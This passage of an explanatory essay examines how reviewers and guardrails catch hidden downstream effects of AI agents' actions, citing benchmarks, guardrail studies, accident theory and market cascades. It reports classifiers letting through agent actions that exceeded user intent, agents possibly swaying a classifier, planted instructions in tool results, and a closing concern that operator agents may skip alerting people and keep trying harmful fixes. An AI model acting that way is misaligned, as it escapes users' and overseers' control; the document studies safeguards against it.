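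Trofimov and Novikov catalogue the ways external effects go wrong and find that the hints can't fully express any of the properties needed to rule out those problems. They treat an outside party's reaction as something the agent's software neither observes nor controls.

### What a wider view costs

There are good reasons to limit what a reviewer sees. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic deliberately hides the agent's messages from the classifier because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic also hides tool results because they can contain instructions that an attacker has planted. When Anthropic tested a version that saw both, it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcripts harder to follow and let the agent's wording sway the verdict.

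The set contained only 52 actions, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The added material consisted of the agent's own account and its tools' output. A short list of triggers from the people who run the ordering system would be more reliable, but the experiment didn't test one.

Knowing the consequences isn't always enough. The full auto mode classifier let through 17% of the 52 actions in the same set. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A reviewer who knew about the standing orders would similarly have to decide whether "clean up the duplicates" covers cancelling twelve orders.

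The most obvious drawback of checking downstream effects is the attention it takes from human reviewers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewing agent approved 713. Spending an extra 30 seconds on downstream effects in each of those 720 reviews would take a person six hours, almost all of it on actions they would approve anyway. Listing every reachable effect would waste more of that time, since most of the warnings in the studies of household rules were probably false alarms.

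Reading takes a model time and money, even though it doesn't get tired. According to Anthropic, each classifier request includes part of the transcript, counts towards usage on some plans and delays the action. Claude Code reduces the number of requests by skipping the classifier for file reads and most edits inside the project. Audit logs might help a model, but it would have to process them on top of the transcript.

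Privacy also limits access. The ordering system's log could show the finance reviewer the prices and quantities of every supplier's orders, and the document store may hold contracts and bank details. Anthropic limits its setup command for similar reasons. The command never reads the user's messages from past sessions, and it needs the user's permission to read even the first word of each command in their shell history.

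Most of these drawbacks come from reading raw records, and the finance reviewer didn't need the raw records. A note such as "Closing an account cancels its standing orders; 12 of these 40 accounts have one" takes a few seconds to read and doesn't reveal any prices or documents. It would have given the reviewer a reason to ask the employee about the orders before approving anything. Finding the rule and writing it down takes the most work, but the company would have to do that only once for each rule, and again whenever somebody changed it.

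## How well models predict effects they cannot observe

If closing an account triggers a webhook that cancels its orders, only someone who knows about the webhook can warn of this, unless a model can infer the effect from general knowledge of how companies operate. Researchers have tested this kind of prediction on business software with hidden rules, and others have built it into software that approves or blocks an agent's actions.

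### A test on business software

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, built their test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. Their installation held made-up data, more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. A business rule makes an immediate change in the database, such as setting one field from the values of others. A workflow can have many steps and involve several systems. The agents had 108 tools for reading and changing records but couldn't see the rules or workflows.

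The test has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent must carry out a job of about 13 steps without violating a stated constraint, such as a ban on publishing flagged articles. In another 50, a model reads a finished series of actions and identifies any violation. The remaining 134 are prediction tasks. In half of these, the model predicts which database changes a series of actions will cause, and in the other half it works out which actions caused a given set of changes.

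In the paper's main example, an agent has to assign two assets, D and E, to User X. Nobody may receive an asset that requires a higher clearance level than their own, and User X's level is exactly high enough for both. Two hidden workflows then interfere:

1. When an assignment changes, the system checks whether the user now holds more than three assets. If so, it lowers the user's clearance by one level.
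2. When a user's clearance changes, the system takes away any assets that now require a higher level.

Assigning D gives User X more than three assets, so the user's clearance drops and the system removes assets User X already held. Assigning E now violates the constraint. Both calls return a success message, so an agent that checked the clearance level only at the start would see no sign of a problem.

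The supplier accounts example follows the same pattern, except that the finance reviewer had no way to check the ordering system, whereas the agent in the ServiceNow example could have rechecked User X's clearance before assigning E.

Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 jobs under two conditions. In one, the agent saw only what its tools returned. In the other, it also received a log of the database changes after each action, including those made by workflows. Each line of the log listed the table, the column, the old value and the new value.

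| Model | Completed, tool responses only | Completed without a violation, tool responses only | Completed, with the log | Completed without a violation, with the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Each job is worth two percentage points, so GPT-5.1 completed 1 job without a violation when it had only tool responses and 7 when it had the log. Sonnet 4.5 went from 2 to 15. However, Sonnet 4.5 also completed 14 jobs while violating a constraint, with or without the log.

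Gupta and colleagues found that agents lost track of records as the changes accumulated and generally didn't try to reverse a violation. The constraints made some jobs impossible, and no model identified these jobs correctly, even though the instructions asked them to.

Finding violations in a finished series of actions is closer to a reviewer's work. A model scored a point only if it named both the constraint violated and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 did this 4% of the time from tool responses and 42% with the log. For series with only one violation, the four models tested scored 10% to 20% without the log and 70% to 80% with it. So the models could often recognise a harmful effect when it appeared in the log. But the log exists only after the action has run, so a reviewer who decides beforehand would have to predict what it will contain.

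### Predicting the changes

The prediction tasks measure how well models can predict effects they cannot observe. The score is the number of changes that appear in both the predicted list and the real one, divided by the number that appear in either. A predicted change counts only if the table, the column, and the old and new values are all right.

A model can score fairly well and still make the errors that matter most. Suppose closing the supplier accounts produces 104 changes: 40 closures, 12 cancelled orders, 12 fees and 40 deletions. A model that predicted only the closures would score 40/104, or 38%, but miss every downstream effect.

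Across series of one to five actions, GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. The models predicted every change correctly in only 5% to 9% of cases. In one of the paper's examples, a single update caused 88 changes across four tables. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly predicted too few changes and tended to miss those outside the table the action was about.

The scoring is somewhat harsh, because a model that writes "0" where the log has "False" gets no credit. Experts also made the tests deliberately difficult by studying the hidden rules and designing jobs that would trigger them, so the 2% and 4% in the table are not estimates of how often an agent would succeed at ordinary office work. All the tasks come from a single platform, although Gupta and colleagues expect the lessons to apply to others.

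### Newer models and readable rules

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 20 of the same 50 jobs. Without extra help, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 35% of the jobs without a violation, and the other three completed 20% to 35%. This looks like progress over the earlier models, which completed 2% to 8%, but the comparison is rough because the sample is small and the scoring differs slightly.

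Gao and colleagues then gave the models a way to learn the hidden rules. After a set of practice jobs, a model looked for changes that the tool responses did not explain, proposed a rule that might have caused them, and tested the rule in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, the model suspected that the system automatically raised an asset's cost if it was above 10,000 dollars. Trials with cheaper assets showed that the system had no such threshold and altered the cost when it created the record.

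The models recorded 54 rules in this way. The researchers compared them with the real workflows and judged 49 fully correct and five partly correct. With these rules and code that checked each action against the constraints, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 65% of the jobs without a violation, and the other models completed 70% to 80%. Without the rules, the code made little difference to most of the models. When the researchers removed the learned rules from the finished set-up for one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, its score fell from 75% to 40%.

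The improvement came from experiments on the system itself. The practice jobs were variants of the test jobs and ran under the same hidden workflows, so what the models learned applied directly. To get the same benefit, the finance reviewer's company would need a copy of its systems that a model could experiment on.

Where the rules are readable, a model can look them up instead. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* with invented tables and rules, so that models couldn't rely on anything from their training. Each action set off three to seven rules. On the same kind of score that Gupta and colleagues used, four leading models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI got about 10 out of 100 without the rules and about 40 with them.

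The difference is clearer when the results are broken down by type of effect. This breakdown uses a more lenient score that covers only which fields will change, not their new values. Without the rules, models scored 56 to 60 on changes to the table that the action modified, because that table's own defaults and limits determine those changes. On changes that spread to other tables, six of the seven models scored zero and the seventh scored 4. With the rules in the prompt, scores on changes to other tables rose to between 64 and 70.

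Nobody could guess an invented rule, so scores near zero are unsurprising. Real companies' rules are more conventional, and a good model might well guess that closing a supplier account cancels its orders. But it could not infer that 12 of the duplicates hold standing orders or that each cancellation costs 500 euros.

Nair and colleagues also built an agent that looks up the rules in the live system before making its prediction. With the same four models, it scored 30 to 32, most of the way from their scores when guessing to their scores when given the rules. It also did better than guessing on the original *World of Workflows* predictions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for single actions rose from 32 to 44. But if access controls hide the rules, the agent can only guess, and it would face that problem at every boundary between the supplier database and another system. Nair and colleagues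 tested the agent only on ServiceNow.

Training a model on past changes is a weaker substitute. One model trained on records from simulated companies scored 92 on similar companies. On the invented systems, with the rules in the prompt, it scored only 41, up from 38 before the training.

Models also made mistakes when they had every rule. In two cases that Nair and colleagues examined by hand, models followed the early rules well but missed most of what the later ones did. They also tended to predict that only one record would change when a rule went through many. A model that made this second mistake with the supplier accounts would warn the reviewer about one cancelled order instead of twelve.

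### Guardrails that predict consequences

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. Many assess whether the action looks safe now, while predictive guardrails estimate what it could lead to. Three recent designs make this prediction in different ways.

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe an action's likely short-term and long-term consequences and compare them with written safety policies. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must propose a different action. Their motivating example is an agent that changes the version of the Python programming language across a whole computer to get one project working, and breaks other software that depended on the old version. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two sets of tests, and up to 21.4% better task performance than guardrails that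 don't predict consequences.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) prioritized speed in *DreamGuard*. They trained a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and estimates both the immediate danger and the risk building up over several steps. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. On tests where danger accumulates gradually, DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, compared with 25.8% for SafePred. However, each design's best results come from its own developers' tests, and DreamGuard had also trained on other runs from the same collection as the test runs.

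*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents software that describes situations by a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. The software counts how often one situation led to another in past runs and uses the counts to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. It intervenes when that probability falls below a chosen threshold. In simulated household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while keeping 80.4% of the original task completion. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, or 15.84 seconds at a setting that raised no false alarms.

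None of these guardrails receives a list of the triggers in other systems. SafePred and DreamGuard work mainly from the task, the agent's history and what the agent can observe, and ProbGuard can only count events that someone has put on its list of facts. The guardrails could learn or infer that closing accounts is risky, but they have no direct way to find the webhook.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined whether the predictions themselves make agents safer. They compared three settings:

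- **No prediction:** the agent acts without a forecast.
- **Optional prediction:** the agent can ask for a forecast and decide what to do with it.
- **Mandatory prediction:** a guardrail checks proposed actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent must revise them for another check.

They used SafePred's style of prediction in two simulated environments, one with digital office tasks and one with household tasks. The digital score measures, out of 100, how well an agent stays within limits on its tools, resources and information. The household score is the percentage of runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks.

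| Model | Digital, no prediction | Digital, optional | Digital, mandatory | Household, no prediction | Household, optional | Household, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

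Mandatory prediction made all four models safer on digital tasks, by 3 to 10 points. On household tasks, it raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's score considerably, lowered Qwen3.5-27B's slightly, and lowered the other two models' scores more. Optional prediction had no consistent benefit. On digital tasks, agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but seldom from an unsafe one to a safe one.

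The mandatory checks also increased the number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from about 135,000 to 850,000 per digital task, a factor of 6.3. On household tasks, token use roughly tripled. For two of the models, digital task completion fell by about 5 and 8 points.

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven models' forecasts on recorded runs. The models judged the risk of the proposed action and of later ones, up to the sixth action in the digital tasks. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when they had to look further ahead. Their overall accuracy could still stay fairly steady, because most actions are safe. For example, if 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

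This test measures distance in the agent's own actions. The nightly job needs no further action from the agent, so the result doesn't directly show how well a model would foresee the lost documents.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts to test whether agents used the information in them. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's digital safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the forecasts, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky, its safety score reached 90.1 but its completion score dropped to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

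The irrelevant text replaced only the explanation, not the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the guardrail could still block dangerous actions. The result shows that the explanations weren't necessary for the safety gain, but it doesn't show that the judgements were worthless. The result also varied by model, since irrelevant text made Gemini-3.7-Flash less safe as well as less productive.

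A forecast can also give false reassurance. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report, asked for a forecast, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The evaluators recorded a violation of an access rule. A "no predicted risk" label next to the account closures might have reassured the finance reviewer in the same way, even if the model had no information about the standing orders.

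### Dry runs and sandboxes

A dry run can replace some of a model's guesswork about effects, as transaction simulation does on a blockchain. Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, has a planning command that lists what it would create, change or destroy. Some details, such as the address that a cloud provider will assign to a new server, don't exist until the change happens, and the plan marks them "known after apply".

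That label at least shows the reader that something is missing, but a plan has no such label for effects triggered in other systems. For example, a company might have a separate rule that runs a program whenever a new server appears. The plan would list the server but not the program's effects, because the rule isn't part of the planned change. A dry run of the supplier update would likewise list 40 status changes but no effects on orders, fees or documents.

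A sandbox, meaning a separate copy of a system, goes further because the action really runs there. The result depends on what the copy includes. If the company copies only the supplier database and disconnects the webhook, the rehearsal closes 40 accounts and nothing else happens. If it copies the webhook's settings unchanged, the webhook sends its message to the real ordering system, which could cancel the twelve real orders.

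To rehearse the whole chain safely, the company would have to:

- copy the ordering system and its current data, and redirect the webhook to the copy;
- run the smart contract on a test blockchain with a test oracle;
- copy the document store and run the nightly job on it.

Somebody would already have to know about all of these connections to set this up. A sandbox that intercepts outgoing messages would help a little. It would show that closing an account sends something to the ordering system, but not what the ordering system does next.

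Sandboxes work best when all the rules are inside one system that the company can copy. Nair and colleagues found the correct answers for their tests by running each action on a test installation of ServiceNow, reading the log of what changed and then resetting the installation. A reviewer with a similar copy could run the action there and read the log before approving the real action, instead of relying on a model's prediction.

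Zhao and colleagues also tried a sandbox in place of the forecasts. On the digital tasks, they first ran each proposed action in a copy of the current environment, checked the result against the safety rules and gave the findings to the agent and the guardrail. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, this raised the safety score from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4, and completion rose slightly. The safety scores of Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash barely changed, at 84.7 and 73.8.

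Violations remained for all three models. The sandbox tested one action at a time and could only detect problems that its safety checks covered, so an action could pass and a later one still cause harm. The finance reviewer's rehearsal could similarly miss the document deletions if it ended as soon as the 40 accounts were closed, because the nightly job would not yet have run.

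## Tight coupling and why it limits review

A reviewer who fails to predict an effect may still be able to stop it. If the ordering system had waited a week before cancelling the twelve orders, somebody would probably have noticed and stepped in. Since the 1980s, researchers who study industrial accidents have argued about when people get this chance to intervene.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

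After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

Two properties make a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line. The other property is tight coupling, which means that parts are linked with so little delay or slack that a change in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

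Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists criteria for both. Complex systems have feedback loops, controls that interact, components that serve several functions at once, and operators who get their information indirectly. The supplier database meets at least the last two criteria, because one status field controls both orders and documents, and the finance reviewer sees neither. The main criteria for coupling are easier to check one by one:

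| Tight coupling | Loose coupling | The supplier accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Processing can't wait | Delays are possible | Orders go within seconds, documents at 02:00 |
| Steps have a fixed order | The order can change | Closure, cancellation, fee |
| Only one method works | There are alternatives | The contract always charges the fee |
| Buffers exist only where designers put them | People can improvise buffers | Nobody built a pause into the webhook |

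Perrow placed whole industries on a chart of the two properties. These are some of his examples:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

A dam can fail disastrously, but in ways people understand. Surprises are common at a university, but people there can usually delay or reverse a bad decision. Only systems in the top right cell both produce surprises and leave no time to deal with them.

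Three Mile Island is Perrow's model case. Four things went wrong, and operators could have handled any one of them. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in hadn't recognized what was happening.

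### The argument against relying on review

Applied to review, Perrow's theory gives an argument with three premises:

1. In a complex system, nobody can foresee every interaction.
2. In a tightly coupled system, nobody can interrupt an effect once it has started.
3. Review before an action prevents only the effects that the reviewer foresees.

So prior review alone can't prevent every accident in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Review could still prevent most accidents, and other safeguards could deal with some of the rest. Perrow drew a stronger conclusion, that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems with the most potential for catastrophe.

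The third premise is too strong. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Likewise, a reviewer who let the agent close only one account would limit the damage to that account's orders, fees and documents without knowing about any of them. The premise holds for a reviewer who can only approve or reject the action as proposed.

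### How far people can foresee interactions

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others challenged Perrow by studying organisations that did hazardous work with very few accidents, including two aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their good records to practices such as training, close attention to small problems, and letting whoever knows most make the decisions in a crisis. If they are right, good practice can prevent accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

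Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) reply in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these were favourable cases. La Porte and a co-author had written that the staff had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. A system that people understand that well isn't complex in Perrow's sense, so its safety isn't evidence against his theory. The researchers had also chosen organisations for their good records, which makes it hard to tell whether the practices caused those records.

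Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of Perrow's chart. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in its most dangerous cell, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is in a safer cell but has a long history of deaths. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Perrow's theory covers only "normal accidents", in which several problems interact. He attributes most accidents, including those typical of mining, to the failure of a single component. He doesn't count even Chernobyl or the Bhopal chemical disaster as normal accidents.

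That defence leaves few cases for testing the theory. Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some industries' coupling partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the chart's reasoning circular. Using his two properties to examine a particular system is safer than relying on his ranking of industries.

Perrow defined accidents in terms of failures, but Leveson and colleagues point out that accidents can also happen when every part works. In the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. In the case of the supplier accounts, each of the company's triggers also did exactly what its author intended, so testing them separately would have found no fault.

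At Three Mile Island, no colleague could have warned the operators that pockets of steam might mislead them, because the plant's designers hadn't imagined it. In the supplier case, by contrast, whoever set up the webhook knows what it does, but the finance reviewer doesn't. So for ordinary business software, the first premise is often true of a particular reviewer but false of the company as a whole.

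### Coupling as a design choice

Leveson and colleagues object mainly to the second premise. Engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Perrow put space missions in his most dangerous cell, but according to Leveson and colleagues, spacecraft designers favour loosely coupled designs.

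Perrow largely agrees. His article describes how separation rules loosened the coupling of air traffic control, and redesign is one of the remedies he recommends. He is more pessimistic about whether organisations will pay for it, because tight coupling is often cheaper and faster. The same trade-off applies to the ordering system. A company that cancels a bankrupt supplier's orders within seconds avoids paying for goods that will never arrive, but it loses the time somebody would need to catch a mistake.

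Even when there is time to stop an effect, stopping it has to be safe. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the sailor can choose only the safe option, and the sky around a carrier is usually fairly empty. But at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. Suspending the supplier company's nightly job has a similar drawback, because it would also stop any deletions that privacy law requires that night.

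### Why a second reviewer may not help

A company that adds a second reviewer to catch effects the first one misses may make its system less safe. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near misses with American nuclear weapons, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites can increase the risks the guards are there to reduce.

Backup checks often fail together. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the dangers visible on their screens. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given danger only 4% of the time. But if both see "40 rows updated, can be set back", neither can see the webhook, and the chance that both miss it is close to 100%. Leveson and colleagues argue more generally that redundancy protects against random component failures but not against design errors.

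People also behave differently when they have a backup. Each reviewer may check less carefully because the other will check too, and managers may let agents make larger changes because two people approve them. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal behind the first in each joint of its boosters. According to Leveson and colleagues, confidence in the second seal contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, and the failure of the first seal led the second to fail too.

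A safeguard can even cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at a Michigan reactor, in which a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. A second reviewer can still be useful, since someone from the team that runs the ordering system would know things that the finance reviewer doesn't.

### A timing test

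Perrow's criteria describe coupling in words, but what matters for a particular effect is whether anyone has time to stop it. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work suggests a yardstick when it describes loosely coupled events as slow "on the scale of human thinking times". This can be written as a test. Intervention is possible only if:

time to notice + time to stop < time until the effect

All the times have to be realistic. "Time to notice" runs from the action until somebody learns that the effect is coming, and "time to stop" runs from then until the stop works. With invented but plausible times, the test gives these results for the supplier accounts:

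| Effect | Time until the effect | Who could step in | Time to notice + time to stop | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled orders | 5 seconds | A person reading the ordering system's log | 10 + 5 minutes | No |
| Cancelled orders | 5 seconds | A program that checks each message before the ordering system acts | 1 + 1 seconds | Yes |
| Deleted documents, accounts closed at 15:00 | 11 hours | An employee who gets a call from a supplier | 2 + 1 hours | Yes |
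| Deleted documents, accounts closed at 01:30 | 30 minutes | The same employee | 2 + 1 hours | No |

Coupling therefore depends on who is watching and when, as well as on the system. The webhook is tightly coupled for a person but not for a fast enough program. The nightly job is loosely coupled in the afternoon but becomes tightly coupled just before it runs.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that anyone will prevent the damage. The nightly job runs without warning, so an employee who doesn't know about it can't see it coming. The employee in the third row doesn't need to know about it, because the faster effects reveal the problem before the job runs. A supplier calls to ask about a cancelled order, the employee traces the cancellation to the closed account, and the company sets all 40 accounts back to "active" that evening. At 02:00 the job finds no closed accounts and deletes nothing.

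The person who notices a problem also needs the authority to act. Perrow saw a dilemma in assigning that authority. Tight coupling requires quick decisions by people at the top, who can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions by people close to the parts, who can recognise an odd interaction. He found no clear solution short of an expensive redesign. In the supplier company, the finance reviewer knows about duplicate accounts and the ordering team knows about orders, so the employee who takes the supplier's call may lose an hour finding the right person.

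### Failures that outlast their cause

The timing test assumes that an intervention works if it comes early enough. In some systems, removing the original cause doesn't help once the failure has passed a certain point. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern and described examples from large computer systems. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own responses keep it there after the shock ends.

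The best-known kind is a retry storm. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. The simulated server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The sender's software resends any unanswered request every four steps.

Suppose a server normally receives 30 requests per step and can handle 35. If a surge leaves a queue of 80 requests, the server clears it in 16 steps. But if the queue is longer than about 140, new requests wait more than four steps, so each one is sent at least twice. The server then receives at least 60 messages per step, and the queue keeps growing even though people are making no more requests than usual.

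This is a problem for a reviewer who considers one action at a time. Suppose two agents each ask permission to send 80 extra requests. Either batch alone is harmless, and a dry run would correctly show this. If both agents send their batches at the same moment, the queue reaches 160 and the storm begins, and cancelling the agents' remaining work wouldn't end it.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to components that disrupt each other as each tries to restore order. The sender retries to get an answer, while the server works through its queue, including requests it has already answered. In their model, making senders wait longer after each failed attempt prevents the storm of retries, as does having the server handle original requests before repeats. This supports Leveson and colleagues' view that designers can remove some of the danger. But once a real failure has started, according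 to reports, operators often have to restart the system or cut off communication to end it.

Bronson and colleagues compare metastable failures to "black swan" events, which are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies them in public incident reports from many organisations and examines 22 in depth. Prediction may be improving. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulators to work out what conditions make a service vulnerable. But an engineer has to build a model of the service beforehand, which a reviewer can't do while a request is waiting.

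### A liquidation cascade in numbers

Some cascades in financial markets are easier to calculate. Suppose three people have each pledged 100 tokens as security for a loan. The token's price is 10, so each pledge is worth 1,000. They owe 800, 760 and 730. If a debt reaches 85% of the value of its pledge, a smart contract automatically sells the tokens, which is called a liquidation. Each liquidation lowers the price by 5%.

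A loan reaches its limit when the token price falls to the debt divided by 85, because 85% of 100 tokens is 85 tokens. These limit prices are about 9.41, 8.94 and 8.59.

Now an agent asks to sell some tokens of its own. If the sale lowers the price by 5%, to 9.50, no loan reaches its limit and nothing else happens. If it lowers the price by 6%, all three loans go:

| Event | Price afterwards | Result |
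|---|---|---|
| The agent's approved sale | 9.40 | Below 9.41, so the first loan's tokens are for sale |
| First forced sale | 8.93 | Below 8.94, so the second loan follows |
| Second forced sale | 8.48 | Below 8.59, so the third loan follows |
| Third forced sale | 8.06 | No loans left |

One extra percentage point in the agent's sale turns a 5% fall into a fall of about 19%. A reviewer who had seen the 5% sale go smoothly would have no reason to expect this. The outcome also depends on small differences in what the other borrowers owe. If the second loan were 750 instead of 760, its limit would be 8.82, and the cascade would stop after one forced sale.

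A reviewer with a list of the loans could calculate all of this, but only for the current price. If other trades lowered the price from 10 to 9.90 after the approval, the 5% sale that had looked safe would take it to about 9.41, just under the first loan's limit, and liquidate all three.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

A cascade of automatic liquidations began at about 20:50 UTC on 10 October 2025, when President Trump threatened new 100% tariffs on China. Many traders had borrowed to bet on rising cryptocurrency prices, and exchanges automatically closed their positions as prices fell. Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts $6.93 billion of liquidations in the first 40 minutes, including $3.2 billion in the minute of 21:15, and $9.89 billion by 03:00. *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling* (Weiss, 2025) gives a far higher total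 and calls it the worst liquidation event in crypto's history. On Amberdata's timeline, a person who noticed the trouble after ten minutes and needed another 20 to act would have acted too late for the worst minute.

It is tempting to assume that each forced sale caused the next, as with the three loans. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tested this on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every position and forced sale. He measured the branching ratio, meaning the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes:

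λ = k × ρ

Here k is the relative price change caused by one dollar of forced selling, and ρ is the value of the positions that the exchange would have to close per unit of relative price change. Suppose $100 million of forced selling lowers the price by 1%, and a 1% fall forces another $15 million of sales. Then λ is 0.15, and total forced sales come to $100 million/(1 − 0.15), or about $118 million. If λ were 1 or more, the selling would continue until there were no positions left to close or something else changed. For the three loans, λ is 1 until none are left.

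On Hyperliquid, the ratio stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2. The selling was still fast, with 88% of it arriving in the first 30 minutes. Garcia Seuma attributes the severity to the size of the original shock, the number of positions exposed to it and the disappearance of buyers. His methods all put the ratio below 1 but give different values for it. The measurement covers only one exchange and one crash, and it leaves out effects that passed between exchanges. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, for example, describes liquidations intensifying on Binance as USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents there.

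The exchange's design helps explain the low ratio. A backstop took over 63% of the forced sales outside the ordinary market, so those sales didn't push the price down further. This is good evidence that designers can loosen the coupling even in a fast market. But Hyperliquid also shifted some losses to profitable traders through auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange closes their positions to cover losses that nobody else will take on. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the day's total at about 2.05 billion dollars and describes an episode in which many accounts lost some or all of their positions within five minutes. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* warns companies that use such positions as insurance to check these rules beforehand. It also notes that traditional markets added safeguards such as circuit breakers, which pause trading, after their own flash crashes.

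Predicting such a crash is harder than explaining it. Garcia Seuma's companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), found no warning sign that appeared before all seven of the crypto crashes it examined. In the later paper, estimates of the branching ratio before a crash didn't reliably separate declines that became cascades from those that didn't, or predict severity. So the first premise of the argument against review holds up better here than in the supplier company, where somebody already knew every rule.

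Even an estimate of one sale's direct effect can be far too low in a crash. On Hyperliquid, the average effect of a trade on the price rose to between 3.2 and 9.1 times its usual level for six major assets. An agent's approved sale that would normally lower the price by 2% could have lowered it by more than 6%, enough to liquidate all three of the invented loans.

### Agents as operators

Because people are too slow to catch and stop many of these effects, one response is to have AI agents do it. Boris Tane, a software entrepreneur, has proposed that agents should respond first when a company's systems fail, and should call a person only when they can't solve the problem. An agent that notices a fault in seconds can stop effects that no human could stop in time.

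Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects some companies to do this and expects it to work in many cases. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he worries about the remaining cases. An agent used in this way is part of the system's controls, and it is more complex than the controls it replaces. If it can't handle a problem, it may not alert anyone, and may instead try a fix that makes things worse, then try another. By the time people get involved, they have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how the two interact, and the agent may still be attempting fixes that interfere with theirs.

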